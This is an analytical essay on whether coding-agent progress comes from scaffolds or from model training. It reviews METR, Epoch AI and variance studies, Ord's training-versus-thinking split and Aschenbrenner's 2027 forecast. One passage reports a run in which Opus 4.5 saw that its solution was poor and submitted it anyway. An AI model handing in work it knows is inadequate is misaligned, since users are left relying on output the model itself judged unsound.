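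People often suspected that METR's plain scaffolds made models look worse than they were. Anthropic and OpenAI had put a lot of work into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and adapted them to their own models. METR (2026) ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also ran GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, a scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them.

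METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these resamples, about what one would expect if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which wasn't a significant difference either. Raising Opus 4.5's token limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

Claude Code prompts the model to keep a to-do list for long tasks, much as BabyAGI did. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noticed only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The tester suspected that the model tends not to reopen items it has ticked off.

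The comparison is limited because people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's agents work alone. METR's confidence intervals are also so wide that the comparison could miss a moderate difference between scaffolds.

Other evidence suggests that scaffolds matter more. Epoch AI's scaffold for SWE-bench Verified is also a simple loop, and models' scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded it in February 2026, along with the test environments and token limits. An earlier Epoch AI article on what the benchmark measures concludes that the score depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's raw abilities. The clearest case is in *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026). The software company EPAM submitted three successive versions of its agent to SWE-bench Verified, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These fixed 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 faults, a total gain of 23 percentage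 points.

EPAM's agent did not help every model, however. Bulut found that GPT-4o scored 26% with it, one of the model's worst results, compared with 38% to 39% with two other scaffolds.

Several researchers have tried to work out how much of the variation between agents comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, but their answers appear to contradict each other.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
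| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulut | 35 SWE-bench runs in which 10 models and 10 scaffolds overlap | Model 81% of the variation in ability, scaffold 14%, the particular pairing 5% |
| Bulut | Runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work | Model 88%, scaffold 8%, pairing 4% |
| *Coding Agents Have Converged* | SWE-bench runs that share a model or a scaffold | Median spread of 15.6 points between scaffolds on one model, and 12.0 points between models in one scaffold |

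Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the samples. The gap between two models of the same generation may be smaller than the gap between a good scaffold and a bad one, but GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5 differ far more than most scaffolds do. When Bulut included all 166 runs, the scaffold's share rose to 38%, but most models on the SWE-bench leaderboard appear in only one scaffold, so there was little data to separate a model's effect from its scaffold's. Even among the 35 overlapping runs, the model's share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 93%.

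Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after adjusting for the test and the cost of running the agent. They used results for 18 models on tests of coding, web browsing and scientific work. Adjusting for cost probably reduces the share attributed to models, because better models tend to be more expensive, so the finding is mainly about accuracy at a given cost. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold designed for the test matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost.

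For recent models, scaffolds seem to matter most for token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the choice of scaffold changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points but could change the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of 40. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of three open models on 642 harder programming tasks, the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in success and the choice of scaffold explained 0.3%. Most of the rest depended on the task or on chance. One of the models, Kimi K3, needed twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in another scaffold.

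### Unhobbling or a better model?

Developers may have trained a newer model with tools, so its success in a plain loop doesn't show that tools were unimportant. OpenAI said it trained o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, to reason about when and how to use tools. A model trained on a very large number of terminal commands keeps that skill when it runs in mini-SWE-agent. Comparing models in the same scaffold therefore measures improvements in reasoning and tool use together.

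The same training may explain why Claude Code had no clear advantage in METR's test. Early scaffolds had to prompt the model to plan, check its work and retry after errors. If a model has learned in training to do these things unprompted, such prompts add little. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that a company can train a model inside its own scaffold while adapting the scaffold to the model. They speculate that this might be why Claude models did so well in Claude Code in their data.

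To separate the causes, researchers would have to train one copy of a base model to reason with tools and another to reason without them, then run both in plain and elaborate scaffolds. They have done parts of this with small open models, but outside researchers can't do it with commercial models.

However, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures that come close to holding the base model fixed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The table gives its figures as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), along with each model's score on an index of overall capability.

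| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than either at predicting text, but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. In this period, OpenAI raised its index scores more by training its models to reason than by improving its base model. The index covers general capability, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain carried over to agents.

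Whether to call this unhobbling depends on whether one thinks the base model already had the ability. Aschenbrenner measures a model's raw ability by its base model, and by that definition nearly all the difference between GPT-4o and o3 is unhobbling. A critic can answer that o3 learned to plan and correct itself during reinforcement learning, so it is simply a better model. Venhoff and colleagues' results for reinforcement learning favour Aschenbrenner's description, though they came only from mathematics. Either way, the improvement is in the model's parameters and would remain without the scaffold.

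Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than five times the compute used for GPT-4, which outside estimates put at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Aschenbrenner's best guess was that effective compute would grow by five orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4. Raw compute has supplied less than one of those five for most of these Claude models, so if his total is anywhere near right, better methods must have supplied the rest.

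The timing of progress also suggests that training was the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's best models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that each speedup came when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning. New tools would explain the difference in timing less well, because both companies had access to search engines, code interpreters and scaffolds at the same time.

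A competing explanation for the later change is that coding agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is accelerating that research, but much of the evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge between the two explanations.

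### Toby Ord's split

Reinforcement learning led the models to give better answers and to write much more before answering. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to separate these effects in 2025 and concluded that most of the improvement on the tests he examined came from longer thinking.

The method needs three scores. Let a be the score of an ordinary model, b the score of the reasoning model when it writes about as much as the ordinary one, and c its score when it thinks at length. Then

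share from training = (b − a) / (c − a)

share from longer thinking = (c − b) / (c − a).

With invented scores of 40%, 50% and 80%, training would get a quarter of the credit and longer thinking three-quarters.

The split between training and thinking matters to forecasters because a company pays for training once but pays for thinking every time someone uses the model. If most of the gain comes from thinking, further gains may soon become too expensive. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers already use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

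The main objection is that the answer depends on which change is made first. Suppose the ordinary model would score only 45% if it were allowed to write as much as the reasoning model. Then longer thinking alone adds 5 points, training alone adds 10, and the other 25 appear only when a model has both. Ord's method adds training first, so it attributes those 25 points to thinking. Adding thinking first would attribute them to training and raise training's share of the gain from 25% to 88%. Neither order is the right one, because each change makes the other more effective. Goemans and colleagues note that extra inference compute did little for earlier models, so the ordinary model's gain from more tokens may well have been small.

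Ord's method can also underrate training because developers trained the reasoning model to think at length, and stopping it early may leave its work unfinished. Its short-answer score would then be lower than if developers had used the same amount of training to improve short answers.

Later results make it hard to extend the split to agents. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 20 points in SWE-agent without being trained to think at length. Quadrupling the tokens available to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. Much of an agent's token use also goes to reading files and tool output, which isn't thinking in Ord's sense. These results are consistent with Ord's figures for exam-style questions in 2025, but they mean that agents' progress since then can't have come mainly from larger token budgets.

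### Aschenbrenner's forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner expected something like a drop-in remote worker by the end of 2027, which is a year away. Three changes were supposed to turn a chatbot into such a worker, and each has progressed in a different way.

Models learned to think for longer through a new kind of training, as Aschenbrenner had predicted. He told Patel that developers would need six months to three years, but OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, three months after the interview. Two years after the interview, Claude Opus 5 was answering hard research questions with a budget of ten million tokens, more than the few million that Aschenbrenner had equated with months of human thought.

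Models needed both a tool and training to use a computer. The tool was easy to provide, as he had expected. For programming, a plain command line has been nearly enough, and models have needed practice more than a better interface. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train Deep Research to search, click and scroll. There is much less evidence about the other tasks he described, such as joining video calls and messaging colleagues.

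Scaffolds have contributed most to onboarding, the step in which a model learns how a particular company works. A long context window is part of the model, but a scaffold selects which files the model sees, condenses old work and keeps notes. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games tripled once OpenAI changed the scaffold to keep the model's reasoning between moves. Onboarding is also the step furthest from complete. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had achieved an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, set the priorities and judge the results, whereas an employee who has settled in does much of this without help.

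OpenAI's next report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives the most direct measurements of how close agents are to working alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
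| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

One can project these figures forward using the odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the shorter tasks, the odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months, a factor of about 2.9. If the odds grow by the same factor in each of the next two seven-month periods, they will reach 6.9 in December 2027, a success rate of 87%. The same calculation for the longer tasks also gives 87%.

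Even the longer tasks fit into one working day, while Aschenbrenner's remote worker finishes projects that take weeks. Actual progress could also be faster or slower than the trend shows. Researchers probably hand over harder work as agents improve, which would make the measured progress too slow. On the other hand, The Rundown AI points out that the success charts in OpenAI's September report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In that report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in.

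According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year at the start of 2026. METR measured a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. At that growth rate, time horizons would reach a working month, about 170 hours, around the middle of 2027, which is close to Aschenbrenner's date. But the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is 11 times the lower end, a difference of about a year of progress at the same rate, and a time horizon only requires a model to succeed half the time. The essay also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of the companies' compute.

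METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that models had nearly saturated its expanded set of tasks by February. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that measurement has become harder. That month, METR also found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Progress has not slowed enough to put the forecast out of reach.

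The larger doubt is whether agents are improving evenly across tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. A company using such an agent as a remote worker would have to know in advance which tasks to give to someone else. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline.
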